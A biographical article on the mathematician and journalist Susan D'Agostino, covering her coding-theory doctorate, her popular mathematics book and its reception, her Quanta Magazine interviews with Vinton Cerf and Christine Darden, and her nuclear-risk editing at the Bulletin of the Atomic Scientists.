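# Susan D'Agostino: mathematician, science writer and technology journalist

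## Mathematical training, university teaching and the move to writing

Susan D'Agostino is an American mathematician, science writer and journalist who gave up a tenured university post to write for general readers. She finished a master's degree at Smith College in 1998 and a doctorate in mathematics at Dartmouth College in 2003. She taught for nearly a decade at Southern New Hampshire University and had left by May 2018. Oxford University Press published her book *How to Free Your Inner Mathematician* in 2020. In February 2021, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit magazine about nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies, announced her as an associate editor. In 2023–24 she held a Spencer Fellowship, an academic-year award for education journalists at Columbia University. Its organizers introduced her as technology reporter at Inside Higher Ed, a news site about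 colleges. The latest interview on her Quanta Magazine author page, with the computer scientist Raj Reddy, dates from December 2024.

### From anthropology to a mathematics doctorate

Most of the evidence about D'Agostino's early path comes from her own accounts. She described it in *Freeing My Inner Mathematician* (2020), an essay for Smith's alumnae magazine, and in *Episode 58* (2020) of the mathematics podcast My Favorite Theorem. The fullest account is *An Interview with Science Writer Susan D'Agostino*, which Allison Henrich of Seattle University conducted in August 2021 for the Mathematical Association of America's blog. The accounts agree on events but differ a little on motives, which bears on whether D'Agostino left mathematics for writing or had been heading toward writing all along.

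In high school she dropped calculus with a failing grade. At Bard College she majored in anthropology, took nearly as many classes in film, and did not study mathematics. Merit scholarships helped with tuition, and she milked cows and mucked out stalls on a farm to pay for books and rent. After college she took a job that interested her for a couple of years before it became routine. At 25, still working full time, she enrolled in a night class in precalculus (algebra and trigonometry) and set herself the goal of earning a doctorate in mathematics, with no deadline. She told Henrich that she had not planned to become an academic and saw the doctorate as a personal test, which she meant to complete without going into debt.

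An improvised arrangement gave D'Agostino most of the mathematics she needed to get from precalculus to graduate school. At a mathematics conference she happened to meet James Henle, a professor at Smith College, who suggested that she spend a year there taking undergraduate mathematics. She told him that she already had a bachelor's degree and had no money. Henle then proposed that she enroll with full funding in Smith's Master of Arts in Teaching and concentrate on the undergraduate mathematics classes it required, which would also prepare her for a doctorate. She quit her job and moved to Northampton, Massachusetts.

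D'Agostino had only one year, and her classmates were much younger and had fewer gaps in their knowledge. In complex analysis, she recalled, they at least knew that the subject was calculus with imaginary numbers. Dartmouth still admitted her to its doctoral program at the end of the year. In 2007 Smith founded a postbaccalaureate program for women who want to prepare for graduate mathematics, and D'Agostino says she was "apparently" its test case.

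In her final year at Dartmouth, D'Agostino writes, her department chair told her that she was no longer a serious candidate for the degree because she planned to be a mother, and she would have lost the fellowship, scholarship and housing she needed to continue if she had taken time off to give birth. She finished the degree under the supervision of Thomas Shemanske, and Henle, from Smith, served as the outside member of her dissertation committee.

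### Coding theory and the dissertation

*Doctoral Degrees Conferred 2002–2003*, the American Mathematical Society's (AMS) annual list of new doctorates, lists D'Agostino's thesis as "Classifying additive codes." The subject belongs to coding theory, the mathematics of adding structure to messages so that a receiver can detect and correct errors caused by noise in transmission, rather than to keep the messages secret.

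Suppose a sender transmits bits over a line that sometimes flips a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. The receiver can't detect a flip in a single bit. If the sender repeats each bit three times, 1 travels as 111 and 0 as 000. A receiver who gets 101 knows there was an error, since only 111 and 000 are permitted, and can take a majority vote. There are two 1s and one 0, so the sender probably meant 1. The vote corrects any single error in a block of three, but it fails if two bits flip, because a 111 that arrives as 100 decodes to 0. If the line flips each bit independently one time in a hundred, the chance of two or more flips in a block is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³. The error rate therefore falls from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000, but the message is three times as long. Much of coding theory is a search for codes that give as much protection with fewer added bits.

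Coding theorists call the permitted words of a code its codewords. In *Additive q-ary code* (2022), the online catalog Error Correction Zoo defines an additive code as one in which the sum of any two codewords is also a codeword. The repetition code is additive. When its codewords are added position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0, 111 + 111 gives 000 and 000 + 111 gives 111.

A linear code must meet a further condition, that multiplying a codeword by any symbol of the alphabet also produces a codeword. Every additive code meets this condition when the only symbols are 0 and 1, but not always when there are more. For example, the number system with four elements consists of 0, 1, *w* and *v*, where *v* = *w* + 1 and any element added to itself gives 0. The code consisting of 000 and 111 is still additive over this larger alphabet, but it is not linear, because multiplying 111 by *w* gives *www*,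 which is not in the code.

Dropping the second condition leaves more codes to choose from, and some of them may outperform the linear ones. *Additive Codes*, from the developers of the computer algebra system Magma, attributes the growing importance of additive codes to their role in constructing quantum error-correcting codes, which protect the information in a quantum computer from noise.

The wider choice also makes additive codes harder to classify, that is, to work out which ones differ by more than a relabeling of symbols. With the four symbols above, the words 00, 11, *ww* and *vv* form a linear code. Swapping *w* and *v* in the second position only gives 00, 11, *wv* and *vw*. Sums of these codewords stay inside the code, but multiplying 11 by *w* gives *ww*, which is not in the new code. The new code is therefore not linear, even though it is the old one with some symbols relabeled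 and catches errors equally well.

One can see the disguise by eye in a small case like this, but not in longer codes. The problem remained after D'Agostino left the field. In *On the equivalence between additive and linear codes*, Abdukhalikov and Ho (2026) still describe telling the two kinds apart as a fundamental challenge, and they offer a test that needs only a code's generator matrix, a compact table of codewords from which one can build all the rest.

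### Southern New Hampshire University

D'Agostino applied for only one academic job, in a search held outside the normal hiring season, and received an offer two weeks later. She told Henrich that she was persuaded by a conversation with the dean, a woman who had earned a Harvard doctorate in the 1950s, when that was rare. She did not name the employer in that interview, but the Council for the Advancement of Science Writing identified it as Southern New Hampshire University in *2018-19 Taylor/Blakeslee Fellows bring varied backgrounds to science writing*.

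It was then a regional school with about 2,000 students, all taught in person, and it had never before hired anyone with a doctorate in mathematics. D'Agostino developed and taught nearly all the courses in the mathematics major herself until help arrived a few years later. She earned tenure and the university's excellence-in-teaching award, and the state's governor recognized her for mathematics outreach to first-generation students in the region. She also served on the governor's task force on science and mathematics education.

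Meanwhile the university became an online provider, and enrollment grew to some 150,000 online students, about 75 times the student body she had joined. D'Agostino admired the school's efforts to hold down costs for its many low-income students, but she told Henrich that she did not want to teach at an institution whose main public identity was online. The dean she admired had also left. Some people suggested that giving up tenure was heresy, but she ignored them.

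A year earlier she had given a different explanation on My Favorite Theorem, telling the hosts, Kevin Knudson and Evelyn Lamb, that she loved teaching but thought the books she had in mind might never get done if she didn't write them soon. In 2018 the Council for the Advancement of Science Writing gave a third explanation, reporting that learning about and managing a medical condition had motivated her to pursue science writing.

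The three explanations are compatible. Her dislike of an online university was a reason to leave it, but by itself would equally have justified moving to another mathematics department. Her wish to write books explains why she gave up being a professor altogether, and the medical experience helps explain why she chose science writing. All of this comes from her own accounts, and the two longer ones date from after the move had worked out.

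### Learning to write for the public

D'Agostino has described her early ambitions in two ways. In her Smith essay, she recalls longing to become a mathematician and fearing that the profession was closed to her. She told Henrich that writing had obsessed her since she was a teenager, and that she had pursued mathematics to supply "fodder" for it. People tidy up their motives in hindsight, and a remark she made in 2021, as a working journalist, would be weak evidence on its own of what she wanted from a precalculus class at 25. However, older evidence supports what she told Henrich.

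In 2001, while a doctoral student, D'Agostino entered a contest for biographical essays on contemporary women in mathematics. Her entry, "A Moment with Vera Pless," won first place in the graduate school category (Association for Women in Mathematics, 2002). The contest drew 92 submissions across all levels, and a sixth grader from New Hampshire won the grand prize.

D'Agostino had interviewed Pless (1931–2020), a pioneer of coding theory, for the essay. Unable to find an academic position in the early 1960s, Pless went to work on error-correcting codes at an Air Force research laboratory in Massachusetts. She later moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and in 1975 she became a full professor at the University of Illinois at Chicago. D'Agostino, who was studying additive codes, was thus already writing about her own field before she had a doctorate or a professorship. This suggests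 that she didn't discover writing in midlife, though it doesn't prove that she pursued mathematics for the sake of writing from the start.

Progress after that was slow, and D'Agostino wrote for years on her own. She took occasional classes at Grub Street, a writing center in Boston, and with The OpEd Project, which trains people to write opinion articles, and she published an essay now and then. She also earned a Master of Fine Arts in nonfiction from Southern New Hampshire University, where she taught mathematics. The MFA is normally the highest degree in creative writing in the United States, so she told the hosts of My Favorite Theorem that she had terminal degrees in both of her subjects. She said she had always kept one foot in each world and had realized that she did not want to live in only one.

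Her training in science journalism came last. In May 2018 the Council for the Advancement of Science Writing chose her from 28 applicants as one of five Taylor/Blakeslee fellows, each of whom received $5,000 toward graduate study in science writing. She planned to start that summer with a medical writing residency at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore and to enter the science writing master's program at Johns Hopkins University in the fall. She took the degree one class a semester, in a low-residency program that let her keep living in New Hampshire and writing full time.

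D'Agostino was already working as a writer and editor before she finished her master's degree in science writing. While still a student, she led the editing of a 2019 collection by women mathematicians, *A Celebration of the EDGE Program's Impact on the Mathematics Community and Beyond*, and published her own book the following year. She had been an associate editor at the Bulletin for about half a year when it ran the notice *Bulletin's Susan D'Agostino earns MA in science writing* (2021) that September. She said in the notice that the program had sharpened her skills for reporting on complex topics.

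Henrich asked D'Agostino how someone with a doctorate in pure mathematics had learned to cover subjects like nuclear risk. D'Agostino answered that she had honed her research skills at Dartmouth and her storytelling and editing at Johns Hopkins. She credited the rest to editors and other writers, including John Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor in chief, who assured her that journalists learn by doing, and a group of friends from the Hopkins program whom she still met regularly. She said that turning scientific papers, with their jargon and passive voice, into prose that a curious nonexpert would want to read was "a daily challenge."

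## How to Free Your Inner Mathematician and its reception

D'Agostino had the idea for *How to Free Your Inner Mathematician* long before she gave up her professorship. She told fellow members of the National Association of Science Writers that she had thought about the book for a decade before discussing it with an Oxford University Press editor at a conference. He invited a proposal, which took her a few months to write. The editor, outside reviewers, the marketing department and the press's delegates (the academics who approve its books) all had a say, and she received a contract about three months after submitting the proposal. She had already written some of the book and finished the rest in nine months. It came out in the United Kingdom on March 26, 2020, and in the United States on May 26.

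*How to Free Your Inner Mathematician* presents advanced mathematics while largely avoiding notation and formulas, a premise D'Agostino considered unconventional. Its 46 chapters fill about 350 pages, an average of less than eight pages each, and include more than 300 of her own sketches. Each chapter title pairs advice with a mathematical topic. The chapter on her doctoral field is titled "Find the right balance, as in coding theory," which fits a subject where extra protection against errors requires extra length. Each chapter also has an exercise, and readers can take the chapters in any order, as the biostatistics researcher Cory Brunson noted when he interviewed her for the New Books Network, a podcast publisher.

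The advice is more closely tied to the mathematics in some chapters than in others. In one chapter title, D'Agostino tells readers to rely on their reasoning because folded paper may reach the moon. A sheet a tenth of a millimeter thick doubles in thickness with every fold. If it could be folded 42 times, it would be about 440,000 kilometers thick, which is more than the distance to the moon, about 384,000 kilometers. Few people would guess so small a number of folds, so the example gives readers a reason to trust a calculation over a hunch.

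Another title is "Be okay with small steps, as the harmonic series grows without bound." The harmonic series is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. Its terms shrink toward zero, but the total eventually passes any number. This is because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. The total grows slowly, taking 12,367 terms to pass 10, which suits the advice. However, the terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on also keep shrinking, and that sum never passes 2. The harmonic series therefore illustrates the advice but gives no reason to believe it. "Get disoriented, on a Klein bottle" is mostly a pun, since mathematicians call that surface non-orientable.

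### The Jordan curve theorem

A week or so after the British release, D'Agostino appeared on My Favorite Theorem and chose the Jordan curve theorem, the subject of her thirtieth chapter. Listeners couldn't see a sketch, so she used capital letters in a plain font as examples. A curve here is a line drawn from a starting point to an end point. It is simple if it doesn't touch itself along the way, and closed if it ends where it began. O and D are simple and closed, C is simple but not closed, and P and B are not simple because the pen runs back into a line it has already drawn.

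According to the theorem, every simple closed curve in the plane divides the plane into an inside and an outside, with the curve as the boundary between them. For example, nobody can get from the inside of an O to the outside without crossing the O. The curve must be both simple and closed. A person standing in the hollow of a C can walk out through the gap. The loop of a P encloses a region, but the stem has the outside on both sides, so it doesn't separate anything.

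Kevin Knudson, one of the hosts, called all this completely obvious, and D'Agostino admitted she had once thought so too. When she first encountered the theorem, she wondered why it had a name and wasn't just "lemma 113.7." People recited it for her and laughed at how obvious it was. She kept asking, and eventually found that the difficulty lies in curves nobody would draw by hand.

Her example was the Koch snowflake. Its construction starts with an equilateral triangle, replaces the middle third of each side with two sides of a smaller equilateral triangle pointing outward, and repeats this forever on every new edge. Each round multiplies the outline's length by 4/3, so the finished curve is infinitely long, though it fits on a sheet of paper. D'Agostino asked listeners to imagine standing right at the edge while the zigzags multiply, and finding themselves inside, then outside, then inside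 again. This description is a little loose, because the standard construction only adds triangles, so a point can pass from outside to inside but never back.

Still, she was right that the edge causes trouble, and the usual classroom argument shows where. *Jordan curves* (2011), an article in the Journal of Mathematics and the Arts, gives the argument as a teacher might present it. If a straight line from a point off the curve to somewhere well outside the drawing meets the curve an odd number of times, the point is inside; if the number is even, the point is outside. The method works for most curves that a teacher can draw on a board, but it isn't a valid proof, because a proof has to cover every simple closed curve, however jagged. For example, a line along one side of the snowflake's original triangle meets the finished curve infinitely often, so the count is neither odd nor even.

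On the podcast, co-host Evelyn Lamb said she had relied on the theorem far more than she understood why it was true. D'Agostino said the same of herself and added that topology, the branch of mathematics the theorem belongs to, had never been her strength. Knudson had played down the theorem as a special case of a more general result, Alexander duality, but then conceded that he had been glib, because results of that kind take a lot of technical theory to prove.

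D'Agostino loves the theorem for what it suggests about choices. Her chapter pairs it with Robert Frost's poem "The Road Not Taken," in which a traveler must choose between two paths through a wood, and she takes both as encouragement to look where other people don't. The poem supports this less than she allows, since Frost's traveler also admits that other walkers had worn the two paths about equally. The theorem is a better example, because a student who considers only the letter O will never find out why it needs a proof.

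### Arrow's impossibility theorem

The fourth chapter takes its advice from the theory of voting. Suppose that three voters rank three candidates as follows:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Whichever candidate wins, two of the three voters prefer the same other candidate. If the group holds two votes in sequence, whoever sets the order can pick the winner. C wins if the first vote is between A and B, and A wins if the first vote is between B and C.

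One might hope that a cleverer voting method would avoid the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that none can, given some modest-looking requirements, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists:

- The method must cope with any coherent set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking must agree.
- No single person's strict preferences may always settle the result.
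- The group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two.

Except in the simplest cases, such as a choice between two options, no method of turning individual rankings into a coherent group ranking meets all four. Majority voting on pairs fails the first because the three ballots above produce a circle instead of a ranking.

Other methods break other requirements. The Borda count, which D'Agostino covers in the chapter, breaks the fourth. It awards points by position, here 2 for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. With the ballots above, every candidate gets 3 points. If voter 2 swaps the bottom two places, making the ballot B, A, C, then A rises to 4 points, B stays at 3 and C falls to 2. A now leads B instead of tying, though no voter has changed their mind about A and B.

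The abstract of the chapter, *Define success for yourself, given Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, describes a dictatorship as the only fair voting system when there are three or more candidates. A dictatorship is fair only in the sense that it meets three of Arrow's requirements, since his fourth is that there be no dictator. D'Agostino uses the result to advise readers to consider the many "candidates" for what success might mean, in mathematics and in life, and then let their own vote be the only one that counts.

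The reversal is neat because a dictatorship that would be intolerable in a country is unobjectionable in one's own life. But the point depends little on the theorem. With only one voter, there are no separate rankings to combine, so Arrow's difficulty doesn't arise. It can return, however, when one person uses several standards. Someone who compares three careers by income, enjoyment and usefulness may end up with the same three rankings as the voters had for A, B and C, and sole control of the decision won't remove the resulting cycle.

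### Curiosity, drive and aptitude

According to the publisher's description, the book reassures readers that mathematical success has more to do with curiosity and drive than with innate aptitude. When the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) honored the book, D'Agostino wrote in her response, printed in the MAA's *Euler Book Prize* (2023), that everyone has significant untapped mathematical potential and that "Curiosity, desire, and persistence matter more in mathematical pursuits than innate talent."

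She supports this with experience and cites no research. In the same response, she recalled that becoming a mathematician after failing calculus had felt "perfectly reckless." She told Henrich that the book was not a memoir but said its title hinted at her philosophy of life. In the chapter titles, she also draws on other people's lives, advising readers to reach for the stars like Katherine Johnson, the NASA mathematician who calculated spaceflight trajectories, to enjoy the pursuit as Andrew Wiles did with Fermat's Last Theorem, and to fail more often, like Albert Einstein.

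Examples like these can't show that drive matters more than talent. Johnson, Wiles and Einstein had a great deal of both, and people who persisted for years without success don't have chapters named after them. D'Agostino's own history is better evidence, but it supports the weaker claim that a failing grade in high school doesn't determine what someone can do at 25, which may be all a discouraged reader needs to know.

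Her history also suggests that help matters, which a debate over drive versus aptitude leaves out. Smith College gave her full funding. In her essay for its alumnae magazine, D'Agostino remembers that Christophe Golé, who taught her complex analysis there, never doubted that she could become a mathematician, and that she soon came to agree. She was certainly persistent, but without her year at Smith she might have had little chance to persist at Dartmouth.

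D'Agostino had already worked on a book about this kind of help, as editor in chief of a 2019 collection on the EDGE (Enhancing Diversity in Graduate Education) program. Her fellow editors were Sarah Bryant, Amy Buchmann, Michelle Craddock Guinn and Leona Harris. Sylvia Bozeman and Rhonda Hughes founded the program in 1998, when American women earned only 13 percent of US doctorates in the mathematical sciences, to counter the high rate at which women dropped out. Bryant and Spott (2019), in *The EDGE Program*, describe its aim as helping women and minority students complete graduate programs in mathematics. The collection combines the program's history with pieces on outreach, teaching, research and the contributors' own lives, and its editors wrote a chapter of testimonials, *The Long-Lasting Impact of EDGE* (2019). The program still runs as an intensive month of training and mentoring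 at the start of the doctorate, and the University of Waterloo's *How Building Community Gives Grad Students an "EDGE"* (2026) reports that it came to Canada for the first time in the summer of 2026.

### Reviews and the Euler Book Prize

The advance praise for *How to Free Your Inner Mathematician* came largely from people with ties to D'Agostino, so it is weak evidence of how other readers received the book. The publisher's selection includes Golé, her former teacher; Hughes, the co-founder of EDGE; Leon Botstein, the president of Bard College, where she was an undergraduate; and Joseph Helble, then provost of Dartmouth.

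Paul Campbell of Beloit College wrote in Mathematics Magazine in 2020 that even in an era of excellent popular books about mathematics, *How to Free Your Inner Mathematician* "stands out, for its spirit, imagination, and liveliness." Roman Murawski's review for zbMATH, a database of mathematical literature, was more neutral. He called it a popular book for people who want to learn about mathematical thinking but have no background in the subject, and noted that it gives detailed solutions to its problems. The publisher excerpted both remarks in its publicity for the book, so their lack of criticism is unsurprising. Ksenija Simic-Muller also reviewed the book in 2020, for Math Horizons, a magazine whose editorial board D'Agostino had joined by August 2021.

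In his introduction to the podcast interview, *Susan D'Agostino, "How to Free Your Inner Mathematician"*, Brunson called the exercises "(honestly) enjoyable." He thought the book would appeal to aspiring mathematicians at any stage, but that its most important readers might be "latent mathematicians" whom the discipline had discouraged, a description that also fits D'Agostino at 25.

The book won the Euler Book Prize in 2023. The $2,000 prize goes to an exceptionally well written book, published in the previous five years, that improves the public's view of mathematics. In its citation, the MAA begins with the common belief "I'm just not a math person" and praises D'Agostino for offering a different story, in which mathematics helps someone grow as a whole person. It calls the chapters "short easily digestible, but mathematically profound," and recommends the book to teachers as a model for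 making mathematics relevant beyond its scientific uses. The closest it comes to criticism is to call some of the topics "standard fare" for popular mathematics books, though it immediately adds that many others are new.

According to the MAA's citation, anyone can pick up the book and understand some quite complicated mathematics, however little time or patience they have. Oxford, the publisher, describes the readership more narrowly, as people at high school level or beyond.

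The MAA's praise matters because the association promotes the teaching and exposition of mathematics, but it isn't wholly independent of the earlier reviews. The MAA also publishes Mathematics Magazine and Math Horizons, and its president-elect, Jennifer Quinn, had written one of the advance endorsements. Most of the recorded approval therefore comes from mathematicians, many of them in one professional community. They are well placed to judge whether the mathematics is sound and the explanations clear, but their approval doesn't show whether the book persuades people who gave up on the subject, since those readers seldom write for mathematics journals.

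## Magazine interviews and nuclear-risk editing at the Bulletin

By the time *How to Free Your Inner Mathematician* came out, D'Agostino was also writing regularly for Quanta Magazine, an online magazine about mathematics and basic science, which published six of her pieces between January 2020 and January 2021. Five were Q&A interviews with Scarlett Howard, who taught honeybees to do arithmetic; Ronald Rivest, who helped invent the RSA method for securing online commerce and wanted low-tech ways to make elections trustworthy; Donald Knuth, a computer scientist who thinks of good code as beautiful expression; the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf; and the NASA engineer Christine Darden. The sixth was an article about the geometry of emperor penguins huddling for warmth.

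She freelanced widely before joining the staff of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2021. The Bulletin listed a dozen places that had published her by then, including Scientific American, The Atlantic, Nature and the Financial Times. She had also held a science writing fellowship from the foundation behind the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, where prizewinning mathematicians and computer scientists meet young researchers. Cerf was about to take part in the forum when she interviewed him.

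### Vinton Cerf and the interplanetary internet

Cerf and Robert Kahn designed TCP/IP, the rules that computers follow to exchange data over the internet. D'Agostino opens Quanta Magazine's *To Boldly Go Where No Internet Protocol Has Gone Before* (2020) by explaining why those rules fail in space, so she can use the interview for other questions. On Earth, a chain of routers passes data along in packets. Cerf and Kahn did not design the network to store data, partly because memory was too expensive in the early 1970s, so the whole chain has to be working at once. If a link breaks, the router discards the packet and the source sends it again.

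Resending a lost packet on Earth usually takes a fraction of a second. Cerf's example in space was a packet that travels 400 million miles to Jupiter by way of a relay on Mars, 40 million miles into the trip. Light takes about 36 minutes to cover the full distance. The sender would therefore have to wait at least 72 minutes for confirmation from Jupiter before concluding that the packet was lost, and a second copy would take another 36. That copy might not get through either, because Mars takes nearly 25 hours to rotate once, and a relay on its surface could still be facing away from Jupiter and have to discard the packet again.

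In 2003 Cerf and a small team introduced the bundle protocols, which let a relay store a packet. He saw no reason to throw data away "instead of hanging on to it until Jupiter shows up." The packet moves toward its destination one hop at a time, and no complete path ever has to exist.

D'Agostino asked whether the interplanetary internet was up and running. Cerf replied that nobody has to build it all at once, because each new spacecraft can carry the standard protocols and become a relay for others when its own mission ends. When she asked whether that had started, he told her about the Mars rovers. In 2004 they were supposed to send data straight to Earth at 28 kilobits per second, a rate at which a one-megabyte photograph takes almost five minutes. Their radios overheated, so they had to send even less. An engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory then reprogrammed the rovers and the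 spacecraft orbiting Mars, from hundreds of millions of miles away, to work as a small store-and-forward network, which was still running in 2020.

When D'Agostino suggested that he seemed to have solved the main problems, Cerf pointed to one that engineering can't solve. Space mission planners want proof that a new system works before they rely on it, but nobody can provide that proof until someone risks using the system on a mission.

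She also asked what the system would feel like to use. Cerf said the delay soon rules out conversation, so people have to send recorded messages, much like email. The delay also makes remote driving difficult. If a signal takes 20 minutes to reach Mars, a driver on Earth who steers a vehicle over a cliff won't find out until 40 minutes after turning the wheel. Astronauts on the International Space Station had steered a small robot in Germany, but from only a few hundred miles away. Cerf thought future crews might orbit a planet and operate equipment on its surface in the same way.

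The protocols also have uses on Earth. Cerf gave the example of an engineer in Sweden who had the idea of using them to track reindeer herds in Lapland, where the animals wander in and out of radio contact. Engineers can calculate when two spacecraft will next be able to communicate, but not when a reindeer will next be in range, so the herds test whether the protocols can handle unpredictable gaps in contact.

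D'Agostino was less probing about the internet Cerf had already built. When she asked whether he had any concerns about it, he listed misinformation, malware, phishing and ransomware, and blamed human nature. He wanted more governance online, though without the surveillance he saw in China, and admitted he had no good answer. Cerf was Google's chief internet evangelist at the time, but the published interview, which D'Agostino or her editors condensed, doesn't include the obvious follow-up question of what Google should do about the abuse.

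### Christine Darden and the sonic boom

Quanta Magazine's *The NASA Engineer Who's a Mathematician at Heart*, published on January 19, 2021, also starts with the science. An airplane pushes air aside and sends off pressure waves that travel at the speed of sound, roughly 340 meters per second near the ground. If it sends off one wave each second while flying at half the speed of sound, the waves ahead of it are 170 meters apart. At nine-tenths the speed of sound they are 34 meters apart, and at the speed of sound the gap disappears and they pile up into a shock wave. A faster plane outruns its own waves and trails the shock behind it in a cone, and people on the ground hear a boom as the cone passes over them.

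D'Agostino explains this in a few sentences, without numbers. Her one slip is to describe the cone as if it surrounded the plane at any speed. Below the speed of sound, the waves run ahead of the plane and no cone forms. Her main point, that the waves bunch up as the plane speeds up, is right and easy to follow.

The boom lasts as long as the plane stays supersonic, so it affects everyone under the route. Darden recalled that after test flights over Chicago and Oklahoma City, people reported damage to sheetrock, windows and good china. She said that in 1971 the United States canceled its program and outlawed commercial supersonic flights over land, a ban still in force when D'Agostino interviewed her.

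Darden's first engineering assignment was to program the equations from a paper on minimizing the boom. The paper assumed that the atmosphere had the same temperature throughout, and Darden replaced this with the real variation in temperature. This matters because sound travels more slowly in colder air, which bends the waves on their way down. Her program took a plane's length, weight, altitude and speed and produced an "equivalent area distribution." D'Agostino explained in a bracketed note that this helped engineers design a quieter plane, but she didn't define the term. Roughly, the distribution specifies how the plane's cross-section, with an allowance for lift, should grow and shrink from nose to tail. With the right profile, the separate waves don't all merge into one sharp jolt before they reach the ground.

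D'Agostino asked whether any working airplanes had used the designs. Darden said that around 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, borrowed two F5 jets and attached panels to one so that its shape matched her group's calculations. Over the Mojave Desert, the unmodified jet made a boom so loud that people in the control room shouted, while the one with panels made a much softer boom. Because the planes were otherwise the same type, this was good evidence that the shape made the difference. In 2018 NASA hired Lockheed Martin to build a new demonstrator, and the engineers expected its boom to sound like a thump.

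Much of the rest of the interview is about who got to do this work. NASA hired Darden in 1967, after her master's degree in applied mathematics, into an all-female pool that did calculations for male engineers. One engineer laughed at her because a program she wrote for him gave the wrong answers. She checked his part of the work and found a sign error. D'Agostino asked, "Was he gracious?" Darden said no, but that he didn't laugh anymore.

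D'Agostino then asked whether this had been a wake-up call, and Darden explained how she became an engineer. She had assumed that the men were in engineering because they had engineering degrees, until a friend told her that some had mathematics degrees. The engineers published papers and got promoted, while the women sometimes didn't know what they were working on. Her supervisor said a transfer was impossible, so she asked the director why men and women with the same background had different jobs. He said nobody had ever asked him that, and three weeks later she was an engineer.

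The director's reply comes from Darden's memory, but other sources support the outline of her career. AIAA's *Christine Darden American mathematician, data analyst, and aeronautical engineer NASA (retired)*, a profile from the aerospace engineers' professional society, confirms that she started at NASA's Langley center in 1967 and gives 1983 as the year of her engineering doctorate. She later became the first African-American woman at Langley to reach the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of the federal civil service. Parker (2025) lists the interview among the sources for *Christine Voncile Mann Darden (1942-)*, an entry on BlackPast, an online encyclopedia of Black history.

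Darden, who had a doctorate in engineering, told D'Agostino that her own background was probably more in mathematics. That August, D'Agostino told Henrich that mathematics remained central to her identity.

### The Bulletin and the Doomsday Clock

On February 22, 2021, the Bulletin announced D'Agostino as an associate editor. Mecklin, the editor in chief, welcomed her to a staff of "brilliant and highly educated overachievers" and cited her experience communicating with leading experts in many fields. After the Darden interview, published five weeks before the announcement, the next piece on her Quanta author page is from October 2023.

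According to the Bulletin's *Closer than ever* (2025), Albert Einstein and J. Robert Oppenheimer started the organization in 1945, together with scientists from the University of Chicago who had worked on the first atomic bombs. The Bulletin calls itself a media organization at its core, with a free website and a bimonthly magazine, in its 2020 annual report, *75 years and counting*. It writes for policymakers, scientists and the public, and its purpose is to reduce the dangers it covers.

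The Bulletin's best-known product is the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for catastrophe. The Clock began in 1947 as a cover illustration, when the Bulletin turned from a newsletter into a magazine. The artist Martyl Langsdorf chose the original time because "it suited my eye," she recalled in the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board sets the Clock every year, in consultation with a board of sponsors that included nine Nobel laureates in 2025. For decades the setting depended on nuclear danger alone, but the Science and Security Board now also considers climate change and other threats.

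The month before D'Agostino's appointment, the Bulletin kept the Doomsday Clock at 100 seconds to midnight. Quartz (2021) reported that the reasons included nuclear weapons, climate change and governments' failure to respond to either. The Clock stayed at 100 seconds in 2022 and stood at 89 in January 2025. In 2026 the Bulletin set it at 85 seconds, the closest it has ever been to midnight.

The board sets these figures by judgment. No formula converts a missile test or a broken treaty into seconds, so the move from 89 to 85 shows that the board thinks the danger has grown, but not how much more likely a catastrophe has become.

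### An associate editor's work

D'Agostino told Henrich that she had one hour-long editorial meeting a week and otherwise set her own schedule. She wrote her own stories and edited scholars' articles for a wider audience. She also read peer-reviewed papers and talked with researchers, some of whom became sources for her stories while others wrote their own. Every few weeks she took up a new subject in depth. As "something of an introvert," she liked to recover from the conversations by writing and editing alone.

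By September 2021 she was overseeing the Bulletin's coverage of nuclear risk. The newsletters from that year give an idea of the subject's range, but they list authors and not editors, so they don't show which articles she edited. On April 12, seven weeks after her appointment, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2021) promoted an article by Seyed Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat, who argued that if the United States did not quickly rejoin the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear program, talks could collapse and Iran would continue enriching uranium.

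The same newsletter featured an article on plutonium. Civilian plants that reprocess used reactor fuel had separated more than 300 tons of it in a form usable in weapons, enough for almost 40,000 Nagasaki bombs. The comparison uses an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) rule of thumb of 8 kilograms of plutonium per bomb, by which 300,000 kilograms would make 37,500 bombs. Few readers have any sense of what 300 tons of plutonium means, and the conversion into bombs helps them understand the amount.

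In September the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2021) promoted an estimate by Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda that Pakistan's arsenal could grow to around 200 nuclear weapons by 2025. It also featured the political scientist Barry Posen's case for NATO reforms, which he thought could save $70 billion to $80 billion a year with little change in the risk to American interests.

D'Agostino was also due to moderate an online discussion on September 21 about the missile silo fields that researchers had recently discovered in China. Her guests were Korda, Duyeon Kim of the Center for a New American Security and Tong Zhao of the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center in Beijing. They were to consider whether the silos meant that China was changing its nuclear strategy or wanted something to trade away in future talks. The question called for knowledge of the region's politics as well as skill in reading satellite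 images, because the images can show that a country is building silos but can't settle why.

Al Jazeera quoted D'Agostino that month as saying that the United States should "take any opportunity to begin nuclear talks with North Korea." The IAEA had found signs that the country was resuming work on its nuclear program. DW's *Why is North Korea reheating its nuclear program?* reports that a steam plant serving the country's radiochemical laboratory, which can separate plutonium, had operated in the first half of the year, and that the agency called the activity "deeply troubling."

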